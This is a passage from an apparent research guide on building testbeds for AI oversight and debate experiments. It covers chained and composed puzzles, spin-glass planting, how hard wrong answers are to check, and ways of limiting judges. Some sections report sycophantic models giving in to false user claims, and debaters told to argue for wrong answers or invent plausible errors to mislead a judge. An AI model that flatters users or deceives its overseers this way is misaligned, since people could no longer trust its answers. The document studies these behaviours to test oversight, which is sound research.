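In a chain, the answer to one problem becomes part of the next. *h1* (2025) builds chains from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using an adapter that turns each answer into a number in the next problem. If the first answer is 12, the next problem might begin with a school that has 12 classes.

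Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* why a chain of problems still has a known answer. If each module is a program that gives exactly one output for each input, so is the chain, and the builder gets the final answer by running it. They connected 300 kinds of problem this way, joining two whenever the output of one had the right type to be the input of the other. Even when the types match, a program may crash or run too long on a particular value, so the builder has to run every chain and discard those that fail.

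They also turned chains into puzzles by hiding the order of the steps. The model receives the starting value, the final value and a shuffled list of steps, and must find an order that turns the starting value into the final one. Several orders may work, so the grading program runs the proposed order instead of comparing it with an answer key. These answers are quick to check, as SAT solutions are, so they are less useful for testing a judge.

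If a system gets each module right with probability p, it gets a whole chain of k modules right with probability pᵏ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this formula. The system must be as accurate on a module inside the chain as on the same module alone, and its mistakes on different modules must be independent. Extra attempts recover only part of the loss. If a system solves each of two modules half the time, two attempts at the pair produce at least one fully correct run 43.75% of the time. Two separate attempts at each module would solve both 56.25% of the time, because the successes could come from different attempts.

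Measured accuracy can be far from pᵏ in either direction. *ArbiGraph* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) gave three models 18 connected tasks, either mathematics problems or short Python programs whose output the model had to predict. It used only kinds of task that the model had solved on all eight trial inputs, then estimated the model's accuracy on each task from repeated runs. Multiplying these accuracies predicted that Qwen3.8-27B would reach the right final answer on 73.7% of mathematics chains, but it did so on only 31.3%. Averaged over different arrangements of mathematics and Python tasks, accuracy fell short of the prediction by 11 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, 35.6 for Qwen3.8-27B and 45 for Gemma-4-31B-it.

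*CodeWalk* (2026) reports contrary results. Models had to work out how the running time of a chain of programs grows with the size of its input. This requires knowing how much output each stage passes on, so a mistake about one stage's output gives the wrong input size for every later stage. GPT-5.6-Sol was right 68.8% of the time with one stage and 35.0% with ten. If it had a 68.8% chance of getting each stage right, independently of the others, it would have got all ten right only about 2% of the time. It may have done better than that because its mistakes clustered in the same chains, or because a slow stage hid mistakes about faster ones. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% to 3.8% when the chain grew from one stage to two, almost entirely because it ran out of time. A small model acting as judge could fail in the same way, so the experimenter should record unfinished verdicts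 separately from wrong ones.

Chains can also hide errors. If the adapter rounds both 11.8 and 12.1 to 12, a wrong answer leads to the right next problem and possibly to the right final answer. Golikov and colleagues saw this often when the next task had few possible inputs, so they dropped the adapters. Instead, the model reports its earlier answers to a program, which returns the intended input if they are right and a different input with a different answer if they are wrong. The same method works for SAT modules. The builder prepares two formulas with opposite output bits for each later position, and the previous module's bit determines which one the solver gets.

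The solver has to work through a chain in order, but once the AI system has written down all its intermediate answers, the judge can check the steps in any order, and several judges could divide them up. If one step is false and the reasoning after it is correct, the chain is again a task with a single flaw, and a judge who checks b of the k steps finds the flaw with probability b/k.

### Parts that share variables

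The work is harder to divide if the modules share variables. Take three variables and three modules:

- A: x and y differ.
- B: y and z are equal.
- C: z is true or x is false.

Each module alone has two or three solutions. If x is true, A makes y false and B makes z false, so C fails. If x is false, y and z must be true, and all three modules hold. The whole task therefore has one solution, although no single module determines the value of any variable. A builder can plant such a solution the same way as in a single formula, by making every module consistent with it.

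Physicists have developed this method furthest, because they need large problems with known answers to test optimisation programs and quantum hardware. Many of their test problems are spin glasses, in which each variable, called a spin, is either +1 or −1. Each coupling connects two spins and favours either equal or opposite values, and violating it raises the total energy. The task is to find a ground state, which is a set of spin values with the lowest possible total energy. This is hard when the couplings conflict. For example, if four couplings form a square, and three favour equal values while the fourth favours opposite values, every choice of spins violates at least one coupling. Physicists call such a loop frustrated.

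In *From Near to Eternity*, Hamze, Jacob and colleagues (2018) introduced a way of composing such problems that a later paper named tile planting. The builder selects unit cubes from a three-dimensional grid of spins so that each spin belongs to exactly two selected cubes and each coupling to exactly one. The total energy is then the sum of the cubes' energies. If the planted values minimize the energy of every cube, they also minimize the total, so they are a ground state of the whole problem. The builder first sets every planted spin to +1, then disguises this solution by picking a random target value for each spin and reversing the sign of every coupling between spins with different targets.

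The mix of cube types controls the problem's difficulty. Depending on its type, a cube has one, two, four or eight ground states, counting a state and its mirror image (with every spin reversed) as one. A cube with only one ground state reveals the values of its corners, which makes the problem easier. The problem would also be easy if almost any values suited every cube, because the cubes would fit together easily. The hardest problems should therefore have cubes with a moderate number of ground states.

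Hamze and colleagues tested this on grids of 512 spins. When at least 91% of the cubes had eight ground states and the rest had four, the problems were roughly 100 to 1,000 times harder than random spin glasses of the same size. This comparison measures how rugged the energy landscape is, but that measure closely tracked the solving times of two other algorithms. The average number of ground states per cube predicted difficulty well, whichever types of cube were used to reach it.

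*Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions* (Perera, Hamze and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in more detail on flat grids, using squares with one to four ground states. The median times below are for grids of 1,024 spins, solved with simulated annealing, a search method that often accepts changes for the worse at first and gradually stops.

| Squares in the grid | Median time to solution |
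| --- | --- |
| All with four ground states | 2.5 microseconds |
| All with three | 1.5 milliseconds |
| All with one | 4.0 milliseconds |
| 35% with one, 65% with three | 3.7 seconds |
| All with two | 19 seconds |

The hardest mix takes more than seven million times as long as the easiest, although the grids are the same size. Combining two easy types also makes a problem about a thousand times harder than either type alone. An experimenter can therefore make the task much harder or easier without making it longer to read.

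But these rankings again depend on the solver. With a method that simulates quantum annealing, grids of one-state squares were easier than grids of three-state squares, the reverse of the order in the table. And because the grids are flat, specialised algorithms can solve all of them in polynomial time. Tile planting doesn't guarantee a unique solution either, so the safe question for an answer key is what the lowest possible energy is. A question about the spins themselves has to compare two of them, because reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, and the builder has to check that the comparison gives the same result in every ground state.

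### Why patch planting came out easier

An earlier method shows how composition can go wrong. In *Patch-planting spin-glass solution for benchmarking*, Wang, Mandrà and Katzgraber (2017) cut a large grid into patches, solved each one, and chose a ground state for each. They then joined neighbouring patches with new couplings that the chosen states satisfy. The combined state is a ground state of the whole grid because it minimises the energy of each patch and satisfies every new coupling.

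The resulting problems were generally easier than random ones. Hamze and colleagues explain that frustrated loops typically don't extend beyond a single patch. The couplings between patches never conflict with the solution, so each one reliably indicates how two patches fit together. In tile planting, neighbouring tiles share spins, so no couplings are needed to link them. On the flat grids, the squares left between the planted ones are frustrated with probability 15/32, so conflicts also occur across the borders.

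Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a D-Wave quantum annealer, a machine built to search for ground states, with 1,097 working spins. They allowed it up to 100,000 tries at each problem. It failed to find the ground state for 83% of random problems, 78% of problems made of two patches, 19% of those made of three and 1% of those made of four. The patched problems were the hardest tenth of those generated, so the machine would presumably have failed less often on typical ones. Using larger or harder patches made the combined problems harder to solve.

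The same mistake is easy to make when joining SAT modules or logic puzzles. If each puzzle already has a unique solution, adding clues that are true of the planted answers, such as "the baker in puzzle 1 and the clerk in puzzle 2 have the same pet", makes the puzzles look connected but only makes them easier to solve. The connection matters only if each puzzle has several solutions on its own and the shared parts select among them.

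Builders can try these methods without writing their own generator. *Chook* (Perera, Akpabio and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source Python program that produces tile-planted problems, XOR problems and several other kinds. The program can also combine problems by subtracting each one's known lowest energy and multiplying the results to get the new energy. Each factor is zero at a ground state and positive elsewhere, so solving the easiest problem is enough to make the product zero. Adding the energies instead would require a solution to all the problems at once.

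### Longer tasks and tasks whose parts interact

The 16-module example is long, but its modules don't interact. Sixteen people could each work on one module alone and combine their bits at the end. *R-Horizon* (2025) criticises earlier tests on similar grounds, because they join questions that have no meaningful logical dependencies.

A judge can still fail on a long task because a person runs out of time and a model may become less accurate on each part. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) attributes some models' failures to attention spread too thinly over a task that nobody has divided into small enough pieces. Golikov and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the first task of an 18-task mathematics chain was 92.9%, down from 98.4% when it did that task alone, even though the first task depends on nothing before it. The way they connected the tasks had no consistent effect on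 accuracy. Listing the tasks out of order lowered Gemma-4-31B-it's accuracy by 16 percentage points but made no clear difference to Qwen3.8-27B's. For these models, much of the extra difficulty came from the size of the whole job rather than from the dependencies between tasks.

Tasks without interaction therefore suit experiments on judges with too little time or attention. They can measure whether a protocol directs the judge to the right module, and whether the judge stays accurate over many modules. Testing whether a judge notices that individually acceptable parts don't fit together requires shared variables. In the previous section's loop of three variables that must all differ from one another, any two of the constraints can hold together but not all three, so a judge who checks them one at a time will approve a contradiction. The same failure can occur with the contract of several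 thousand pages, because two clauses hundreds of pages apart may be incompatible even if each is reasonable. Chains fall between tasks without interaction and tasks with shared variables, as do real workflows such as the long sequences of dependent service calls in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026). They test whether the judge notices that a later step used something other than the earlier step's answer, but each such error involves only two neighbouring steps.

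An experimenter can measure the two effects separately. *LooGLE v2* (2025) did this for questions about financial reports by giving models either the full reports or only the values and formulas needed for the answer. On most of the tasks, accuracy was lower without the full reports, so length was probably not the main obstacle there, although the extracts may have left out something useful.

The experimenter can keep the text of a composed task the same and change only the question. For example, all 16 formulas stay in place, but in one version only four of the bits count towards the parity. If a judge does much better on this version than on the full task, the difficulty came from the number of modules to solve. If it doesn't, the difficulty may come from the amount of text. However, models sometimes solve modules that the question doesn't require. When Golikov and colleagues disconnected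 a branch of tasks from the final question, GPT-OSS-120B still solved all seven of the tasks they checked on that branch in 83% of runs. To test the effect of interaction between modules, the experimenter can compare modules that share variables with the same modules after renaming the variables so that none are shared. Both versions have the same number of clauses and take equally long to read, but only the first can contain a contradiction that can't be found in any single module.

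## Setting how hard the task is to check

Adding modules or making them share variables makes a task harder, but an oversight experiment needs the task to become harder for the judge to check, not just harder for the strong system to solve. If only solving gets harder, the strong system begins to fail while the judge can still check its reports without help.

### Solving and checking can come apart

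Solving eight linear equations in eight unknowns by hand takes a person a long time, but rejecting a wrong solution only takes finding one equation that the proposed values don't satisfy. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) generated 26 systems with four, six or eight unknowns and made wrong answers by shifting every value by 1 or 2. With eight unknowns, each wrong answer fails at least seven of the eight equations, so checking almost any one of them is enough to reject it. Adding unknowns makes such tasks much harder to solve but barely harder to check, which is the opposite of what a testbed needs.

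How hard an answer is to check can also depend on what the right answer is. The knapsack problem asks whether some selection from a set of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. As with SAT, a "yes" is much easier to confirm than a "no". In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) gave 20 people 56 such problems each. The participants were right 78% of the time, and did worse on problems near the threshold between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable. Whether the right answer was "yes" or "no" made no clear difference to their accuracy, so the two kinds of problem were about equally hard to solve, even though they are not equally hard to check. An experimenter who mixes them should report the judge's accuracy on each separately.

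The evidence that language models find checking easier than solving is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would grade exactly as many steps correctly as it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

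Constraint puzzles that are harder to solve also tend to be harder to check. *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty* found that solvers needed more search on unsolvable problems when the smallest contradictory part of the problem was larger. Adding a false answer to a puzzle makes it unsolvable. A false answer that takes many clues to refute therefore probably comes from a puzzle that is also hard to solve, so the experimenter has to measure both difficulties.

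Designers can control how hard a task is to check either by changing the task or by limiting the judge. Limiting the judge has the advantage of leaving the strong system's task unchanged.

| Control | Effect on solving | Effect on checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More modules | More work | More places for an error, unless a critic names the module |
| Longer chains | More chances to go wrong | More steps, but each is no harder |
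| More clues needed to refute the false answer | Usually harder | Harder |
| More irrelevant statements | Harder to find what matters | Little harder if the argument cites the relevant ones |
| Less time or a smaller reasoning budget for the judge | None | Harder |
| Fewer tools for the judge | None | Often much harder |
| A narrower view of the material | None | The judge can check only what the protocol reveals |

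### The fewest clues that refute an answer

Yang and colleagues measure the checking difficulty of a false claim by the smallest number of clues that cannot all hold if the claim is true. They call this number min_k. The grid puzzle used earlier, in which Ana, Ben and Cleo live in houses 1 to 3 and each owns a cat, a dog or a fish, shows how it works. The clues were:

1. Ben lives immediately to the right of Ana.
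2. The dog lives in house 3.
3. Cleo owns the dog.
4. Ana does not own the cat.

The solution puts Ana and the fish in house 1, Ben and the cat in house 2, and Cleo and the dog in house 3. False claims about it vary a lot in how much of the puzzle the reader must use to check them.

| False claim | min_k | Clues | Refutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben owns the dog | 1 | 3 | Cleo owns it |
| Ben owns the fish | 2 | 3, 4 | Cleo has the dog, which leaves Ana the cat |
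| Ana lives in house 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Ben would be in house 3, but Cleo lives there with the dog |
| The fish lives in house 2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Cleo is in house 3, so Ana is in 1 and Ben in 2. Ben would own the fish, which leaves Ana the cat |

To show that the last claim really needs four clues, the builder drops each clue in turn and looks for an arrangement that fits the rest:

- Without clue 1: Ben and the cat, Ana and the fish, Cleo and the dog, in houses 1 to 3.
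- Without clue 2: Cleo and the dog, Ana and the fish, Ben and the cat.
- Without clue 3: Cleo and the cat, Ana and the fish, Ben and the dog.
- Without clue 4: Ana and the cat, Ben and the fish, Cleo and the dog.

The fish is in house 2 every time. Since dropping any one clue makes the claim possible again, every refutation must use all four.

Checking difficulty is a property of the claimed answer, not of the puzzle or the question. If the question is which pet lives in house 2, clue 2 alone refutes "the dog", but refuting "the fish" takes all four clues. A builder can therefore change the checking difficulty by swapping one wrong answer for another, without changing the text, the question or the right answer.

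Yang and colleagues' generator computes min_k for every wrong value of each eligible question and keeps a question only if some wrong answer reaches the target depth. Two independent solvers agreed on all 6,854 claims in a trial. For claims that need up to 12 clues, the builders also confirmed that no smaller set works by exhaustively searching up to 11.6 million subsets per claim. Exhaustive search was infeasible at 16 clues, so they relied on a more general version of the clue-dropping argument above. The same measure applies to SAT modules, with clauses in place of clues. Finding the smallest contradictory set is very hard in general, so a builder may have to settle for a small set found by random search, which gives only an upper limit on min_k.

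The value of min_k also doesn't reflect how the reasoning divides into steps. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (Espasa, Gent and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that solves a puzzle by repeatedly finding a small set of constraints that rules out one value. Its solutions matched published guides for human solvers 89% of the time on average. A claim that needs 16 clues may therefore break into a chain of deductions that each use two or three. A debater who lays out that chain makes the judge's work much easier, although min_k stays the same.

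### Models that give in to false answers

Yang and colleagues used the measure to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users. They built 12 puzzles and asked a shallow question and a deep question about each, using the same list of clues. Refuting the wrong answer takes one clue for the shallow question and 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues for the deep one. A model first answered the question alone. A scripted user then insisted on the wrong answer three times, sometimes adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal. The experimenters counted how often the model endorsed the wrong answer at the end, excluding conversations in which it had done so from the start.

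With reasoning switched off, eight models gave in on 6.4% of shallow questions and 29.7% of deep ones. Every model did worse on the deep questions. The rate was 48.0% for claims that needed 12 or 16 clues. The rate rose at different depths for different models. GLM-5.2 went from 13.2% at 4 clues to 66.7% at 8, while Claude-Sonnet-5 stayed near zero through 8 clues and reached 29.7% at 12.

Two of the models repeated the test at maximum reasoning effort, and neither accepted any false answers. On deep questions, the rate of accepting false answers fell to zero from 19.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5 and from 12.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of Claude-Sonnet-5's drop is an artefact of missing replies, because it exceeded its limit of 64,000 tokens on some of the largest puzzles. On conversations observed at both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

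This experiment measures how often models yield to users, so it bears on judges only by analogy. The user offers no evidence, and developers train models to please users, whereas a judge in a debate sees reasons from both sides and has usually not committed to an answer. The matched questions also don't isolate how hard an answer is to check, because a single clue fixes the answer to each shallow question, which makes it easier to solve as well as to check. On deep questions, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't, so much of the effect may come from solving ability. Pairing two wrong answers to the same question, as with the dog and the fish, would better isolate the difficulty of checking.

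### What makes a puzzle hard for people

There is little good evidence that difficulty for a human judge can be set by counting how much work a solver does, though this would be convenient. He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty*, tested the idea on nonograms, puzzles in which numbers beside each row and column give the lengths of the runs of filled cells. They generated 1,000 puzzles of the same size and density, chose six with low, middling and high numbers of solver conflicts (contradictions reached during the search), and had 67 students attempt three each. The rank correlation between conflicts and reported difficulty was zero. For the other two solver counts it was −0.26, and none of the counts predicted how long people took or how many mistakes they made.

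With only six puzzles, a correlation had to be about 0.89 or higher to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

But a much larger dataset gave a similar result. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) used solving times for over 1,700 puzzles from two websites, with an average of more than 100 solvers per puzzle. The number of backtracking steps a simple program needed correlated with human solving time at only 0.16 on one site and 0.25 on the other. The number of digits printed in the starting grid predicted solving time slightly better.

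Models of human deduction predicted solving time far better. One of Pelánek's measures applies when the two simplest Sudoku techniques can't fill any more cells. It counts how many simple steps it takes to show that each wrong digit for a cell leads to a contradiction. This measure is closely related to min_k, and its correlations with solving time were 0.68 and 0.83. Another measure counts how many cells a solver could fill next. A puzzle with ten such cells is easier than one with two, even if each deduction is equally simple. Combining these two measures with two existing Sudoku ratings gave correlations of 0.84 and 0.95.

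Builders can directly use the approach in *ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026), which defines advanced puzzle strategies as combinations of simpler ones. Its generator removes a clue only if the solution stays unique and a solver limited to the permitted strategies can still find it. However, Shahid and Rothe validated the resulting difficulty levels against a program, so a builder with human judges would still have to test them on people.

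SAT is less well studied. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, presented 3-SAT formulas as light bulbs with switches. Each formula had five variables, and participants had 110 seconds to decide whether all the bulbs could be lit. They were right 87% of the time overall, and less often near the threshold. Extra clauses slowed them down but had no significant effect on accuracy.

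Distance from the threshold is thus useful for setting average difficulty, but less useful for picking individual formulas. A measure based on how many clauses can hold at once explained 74% of the differences in accuracy between route-planning problems and 47% between knapsack problems, but only 17% between SAT formulas. One reason may be that the measure is zero for every formula with a solution, so it can't be used to rank those formulas. *Not so smart?* reports that people asked for the best selection in a knapsack problem found it only 50.3% of the time. They did worse when they had to choose more items correctly before a simple rule of thumb could complete the selection.

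In the SAT result, people made errors on one formula in eight when there were only 32 combinations to consider. Each module in the 16-module example has over a million combinations, so an unaided person with half an hour is unlikely to solve even one module.

### Length and irrelevant statements

In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) built puzzles with three separate controls. Each puzzle describes several people, then lists statements that change their attributes in order, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." The question asks for one attribute of one person after the last statement. The first control, d, sets the number of people, the number of attributes and how many conditions a statement can contain. The second, N, is the number of statements, from 20 to 250. The third is the percentage of statements that affect the person the question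 asks about.

Increasing the puzzles' length lowered accuracy the most across the 22 models tested. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% with 20 statements to 76% with 250, and only one other model stayed above 50% at that length. Part of the drop was due to the limit of 32,000 tokens for each puzzle and reply, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles.

Irrelevant statements had a less obvious effect. Most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant, and better at both extremes. This is probably because the total length was fixed. With 100 statements, a model has only five changes to follow when 5% are relevant, and only five statements to ignore when 95% are. To measure distraction by itself, an experimenter should keep the relevant statements fixed and add irrelevant ones, although this makes the text longer.

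All of these scores measure solving. In an oversight experiment, an honest debater can cite the five statements that matter, so the judge has little reason to read the rest. Adding irrelevant material is therefore a good way to test whether a protocol directs the judge's attention.

### Limiting the judge

A judge who can run a SAT solver faces no oversight problem on a plain formula, because the solver finishes all 16 modules of the example in well under a second and the judge can ignore the AI system. The experimenter can forbid solvers on the grounds that no such program exists for most real work, such as reviewing a contract, but the results then apply only to judges without a tool that settles the question.

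Writing puzzles in words gives some protection against a judge with a solver, because the judge has to translate them first. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026), language models translated grid puzzles for an exact solver, which reported back if a translation had no solution or several. On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 0% to 51.5%. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions gained nothing overall (66.1% without the solver, 65.7% with it), because its translation mistakes on small puzzles cancelled its gains on large ones. A tool can therefore help one judge and not another, even if they are about the same size.

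For an AI judge, the reasoning budget may matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 24.4% of Yang and colleagues' deep questions with reasoning off and 98.1% with it at the maximum. But a tight budget can cause failures that have little to do with the task's difficulty. Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per reply on the ZebraLogic puzzles. The version of the small Qwen3 model trained to reason at length scored 27.5% without a solver, presumably because it often ran out of tokens before answering.

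The experimenter can also restrict what the judge sees. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that people can settle some disputes about solutions they cannot follow as a whole, if a critic points to an error that is visible in a short excerpt. In the 16-module task, a critic could show the judge one clause and the three values that break it. The judge could confirm the error in seconds without seeing the other 1,359 clauses. But a judge who sees only excerpts can't tell whether a debater has left out something important, so this restriction suits tasks in which one local error settles the dispute.

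### Calibrating with the real judge

None of these measures predicts a particular judge's accuracy well enough to replace a pilot. Franco, Doroc and colleagues chose the number of variables and the time limit for their SAT task from pilot data, aiming for about 85% accuracy. An oversight experiment has to aim at several targets at once:

1. Fix the judge first, including the time limit, tools, reasoning budget and view of the material. A change to any of these invalidates the pilot.
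2. Generate tasks at several settings of one control, such as 1, 4, 8 and 16 modules, and keep the others constant. Repeat for each control.
3. Run the judge alone and the strong system alone on the same tasks.
4. Show the judge single steps from arguments, half of them faulty, and ask which are right. A judge who is near chance here can't benefit from any argument, however honest.
5. Plot the three accuracies against the control. Keep the settings at which the judge alone is near chance, the strong system is right at least 90% of the time, and the judge reliably recognises a faulty step.
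6. Confirm the chosen settings on fresh tasks, because some will have looked suitable by luck.

With a parity question, a fairly small difference in accuracy on each module produces a large difference in accuracy on the whole task. By the formula in the previous section, if mistakes are independent, a judge who gets 80% of modules right will answer 50.8% of eight-module tasks correctly, while a system that gets 99% of modules right will answer 92.5% correctly.

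Each setting also needs enough tasks to measure the judge's accuracy precisely. If a judge scores 50% on 100 tasks with two possible answers, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. With 400 tasks, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%. An AI judge can easily do 400 tasks per setting, but a human judge can't, so the experimenter may have to pool results across people or test fewer settings.

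The strong system may fail a pilot because it can't find the answer or because it can't write out a full argument within its budget. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) separates these causes in its instructions for building proof tasks. The builder first gives a strong model the reference solution and checks that it can complete the proof within the budget, then tests a weaker model on the ordinary task. The builder also keeps the calibration records separate from the final results.

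The suitable settings change unevenly as new models are released. In Kaiser and colleagues' data, the estimated length at which accuracy falls to 50% rose by about a quarter in four months, from 132 statements for o4-mini, released in April 2025, to 164 for GPT-5 mini, released that August. On the 2025 ZebraLogic puzzles, the best leaderboard entry without tools had reached 91.7% by November 2026. Skaisgiris and colleagues added 400 larger puzzles to extend the range. Changing a model's reasoning setting can have a bigger effect than either of these improvements. GPT-5.6-Luna went from 24.4% to 98.1% with such a change.

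An experimenter can keep an AI judge constant by using a model with downloadable weights and saving the exact version, so that only the strong system changes. Human judges are harder to keep constant because they improve with practice. Pelánek had to discard the first 600 days of data from one Sudoku site because its users kept getting faster. An experimenter who works with the same people for weeks should therefore include some unaided tasks throughout, and make the tasks harder if the judges start to solve them unaided.

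## Producing wrong answers and flawed arguments

The modules of a composed task determine its right answer. On a parity question they also determine the wrong one, since the only options are "odd" and "even". But a debater defending the wrong answer has to give reasons, and clumsy reasons make almost any protocol look safe. The experimenter therefore needs flawed arguments that could fool the judge, and a record of where each one goes wrong. Without that record, the experimenter can't distinguish a judge who found the error from one who rejected the argument for a bad reason.

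### Where false arguments come from

A builder can take a correct derivation, alter one step and redo everything after it. This is a correct derivation for the grid puzzle used earlier, in which Ana, Ben and Cleo each own a pet:

1. The dog lives in house 3 and Cleo owns it, so Cleo lives in house 3.
2. Ben lives immediately to the right of Ana, so Ana is in house 1 and Ben in house 2.
3. Ana does not own the cat, and the dog is Cleo's, so Ana owns the fish.
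4. Ben therefore owns the cat, which lives in house 2.

To argue that the fish lives in house 2, the builder changes step 3 to "Ben does not own the cat, and the dog is Cleo's, so Ben owns the fish" and step 4 to "The fish therefore lives in house 2". Refuting that claim from scratch takes all four clues (its min_k is 4), but a judge who sees the argument can refute it by comparing step 3 with clue 4.

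An argument made by altering one step of a correct solution contains a single isolated error, whereas a confused or dishonest model may make several related ones. Careless editing also leaves traces, such as a later step that still uses the original value. Altering a step doesn't always change the answer. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 corrupt worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance, then reviewed the results by hand. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the right answer.

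For a SAT module, the false argument is a list of values. A random list breaks about one clause in eight, which is ten or eleven of the 85 clauses in each module of the 16-module example. A judge who spot-checks 20 clauses will find a broken one about 95% of the time, but only 24% of the time if the list breaks a single clause. The exhaustive search that certified the module tries every combination of values, so it can pick out one that gives the wrong output bit and breaks only one clause. If there is none, the builder discards the formula. However, one clause and three values are always enough to expose such a flaw, and a short program finds it at once. These false arguments therefore test whether a protocol leads the judge to the broken clause, but hardly test whether the judge can follow an argument.

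Errors that models make unprompted are more natural, but collecting them distorts the sample. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 medical exam questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong according to the answer key. On 97 of the questions, neither of two clinicians gave the key's answer. Some of those questions may just be hard, but selecting cases where a model disagrees with the key also selects cases where the key is wrong. Composed tasks avoid this problem because the key is certain. The sample is still distorted, though, because a model's errors cluster on the hardest modules and in its own blind spots, which a judge from the same model family may share. Errors are also limited in number, since a system that gets 99% of modules right makes only ten errors per thousand.

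The most common approach in debate experiments is to tell a model which side to defend. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had to argue for an assigned statement and could not concede. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training with AI feedback, one set of instructions requires a debater to convince the judge of the incorrect conclusion about another model's solution. If the solution is correct, the debater has to invent a plausible error in it.

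Models may argue weakly for answers they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect in debates where one model chose its stance and its opponent was given the other. If the same holds for questions with a right answer, a model assigned the wrong side is a weaker opponent than one that sincerely holds the false belief, and the protocol looks safer than it is. GPT-4's deceptive drafts for difficult science questions were also weak. Recchia and colleagues hired specialists to make the drafts more convincing, and the specialists changed 165 of 198.

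Assigned arguments also come without a label marking the error. On a composed task, the experimenter can fix this by requiring debaters to state their values or intermediate answers, which a program can check against the key. Since the four methods are biased in different directions, it is worth using at least two and reporting the judge's accuracy on each separately.

### Programs that check criticisms

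Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, were early users of artificial tasks for this kind of work. They trained language models to criticise answers, and wrote programs that could check the criticisms as well as the answers. There were four tasks:

- Add two six-digit numbers. A valid criticism names a wrong digit and gives the right one.
- Find values that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. A valid criticism names a clause that fails.
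- Put a list of words in alphabetical order. A valid criticism names a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order.
- Answer several questions about a passage. A valid criticism names a wrong answer and corrects it.

The tasks were chosen so that checking a criticism is easier than doing the task, and their difficulty was adjusted so that most models found them hard but possible. Each model first learned the tasks from 100,000 generated problems. It then trained on its own answers, half of them wrong, using 100,000 examples to learn to judge whether an answer has a flaw and 50,000 to learn to point the flaw out.

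Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to tell that an answer is flawed with its ability to identify the flaw. They had the model write two answers to the same problem, then chose between them using either its estimate of whether each was flawed or the validity of its criticism of each. On 3-SAT, the estimates picked better answers than the criticisms did, so the models could to some extent detect that a set of values was wrong without being able to name a broken clause. The real gap may be larger, because the checking program threw out invalid criticisms, which slightly favoured that method. On addition and the reading questions, the criticisms did better, so the gap depends on the task.

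The same project tested people on deliberately misleading summaries. The writer of each summary recorded the intended flaw, and other people looked for problems with no time limit. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% when they also saw eight criticisms written by a model. The writers' records let the experimenters rule out that people were just accepting more bad criticisms. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, so help could improve results less than on a task designed to make the judge fail.

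### Errors marked by experts

*FindTheFlaws* extends this approach to subjects where no program can check a criticism, by having experts mark the errors. One of the datasets in the published version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is CELS, which covers contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar.

| Dataset | Solutions or arguments | Marked reliable | Source of the flaws |
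| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 | 222 | GPT-4's own errors |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 396 | 382 | GPT-4's deceptive drafts, mostly revised by specialists |
| Modified TheoremQA | 190 | 190 | One altered step |
| Python650 | 1,296 | 1,266 | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted, and faulty arguments about code |
| CELS | 452 | 372 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arguing for both answers |

The experimenters asked models whether each solution was right and, if it was flawed, what the error was. These results from the 2025 version are for models released in late 2024 and early 2025:

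| | GPQA Diamond Plus: verdict right | Error identified | Adversarial MedQA: verdict right | Error identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.1% | 65.4% | 83.3% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini | 75.7% | 61.8% | 84.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 41.0% | 62.0% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.2% | 31.4% | 45.0% | 5.0% |
| One clinician | – | – | 57.7% | 34.4% |

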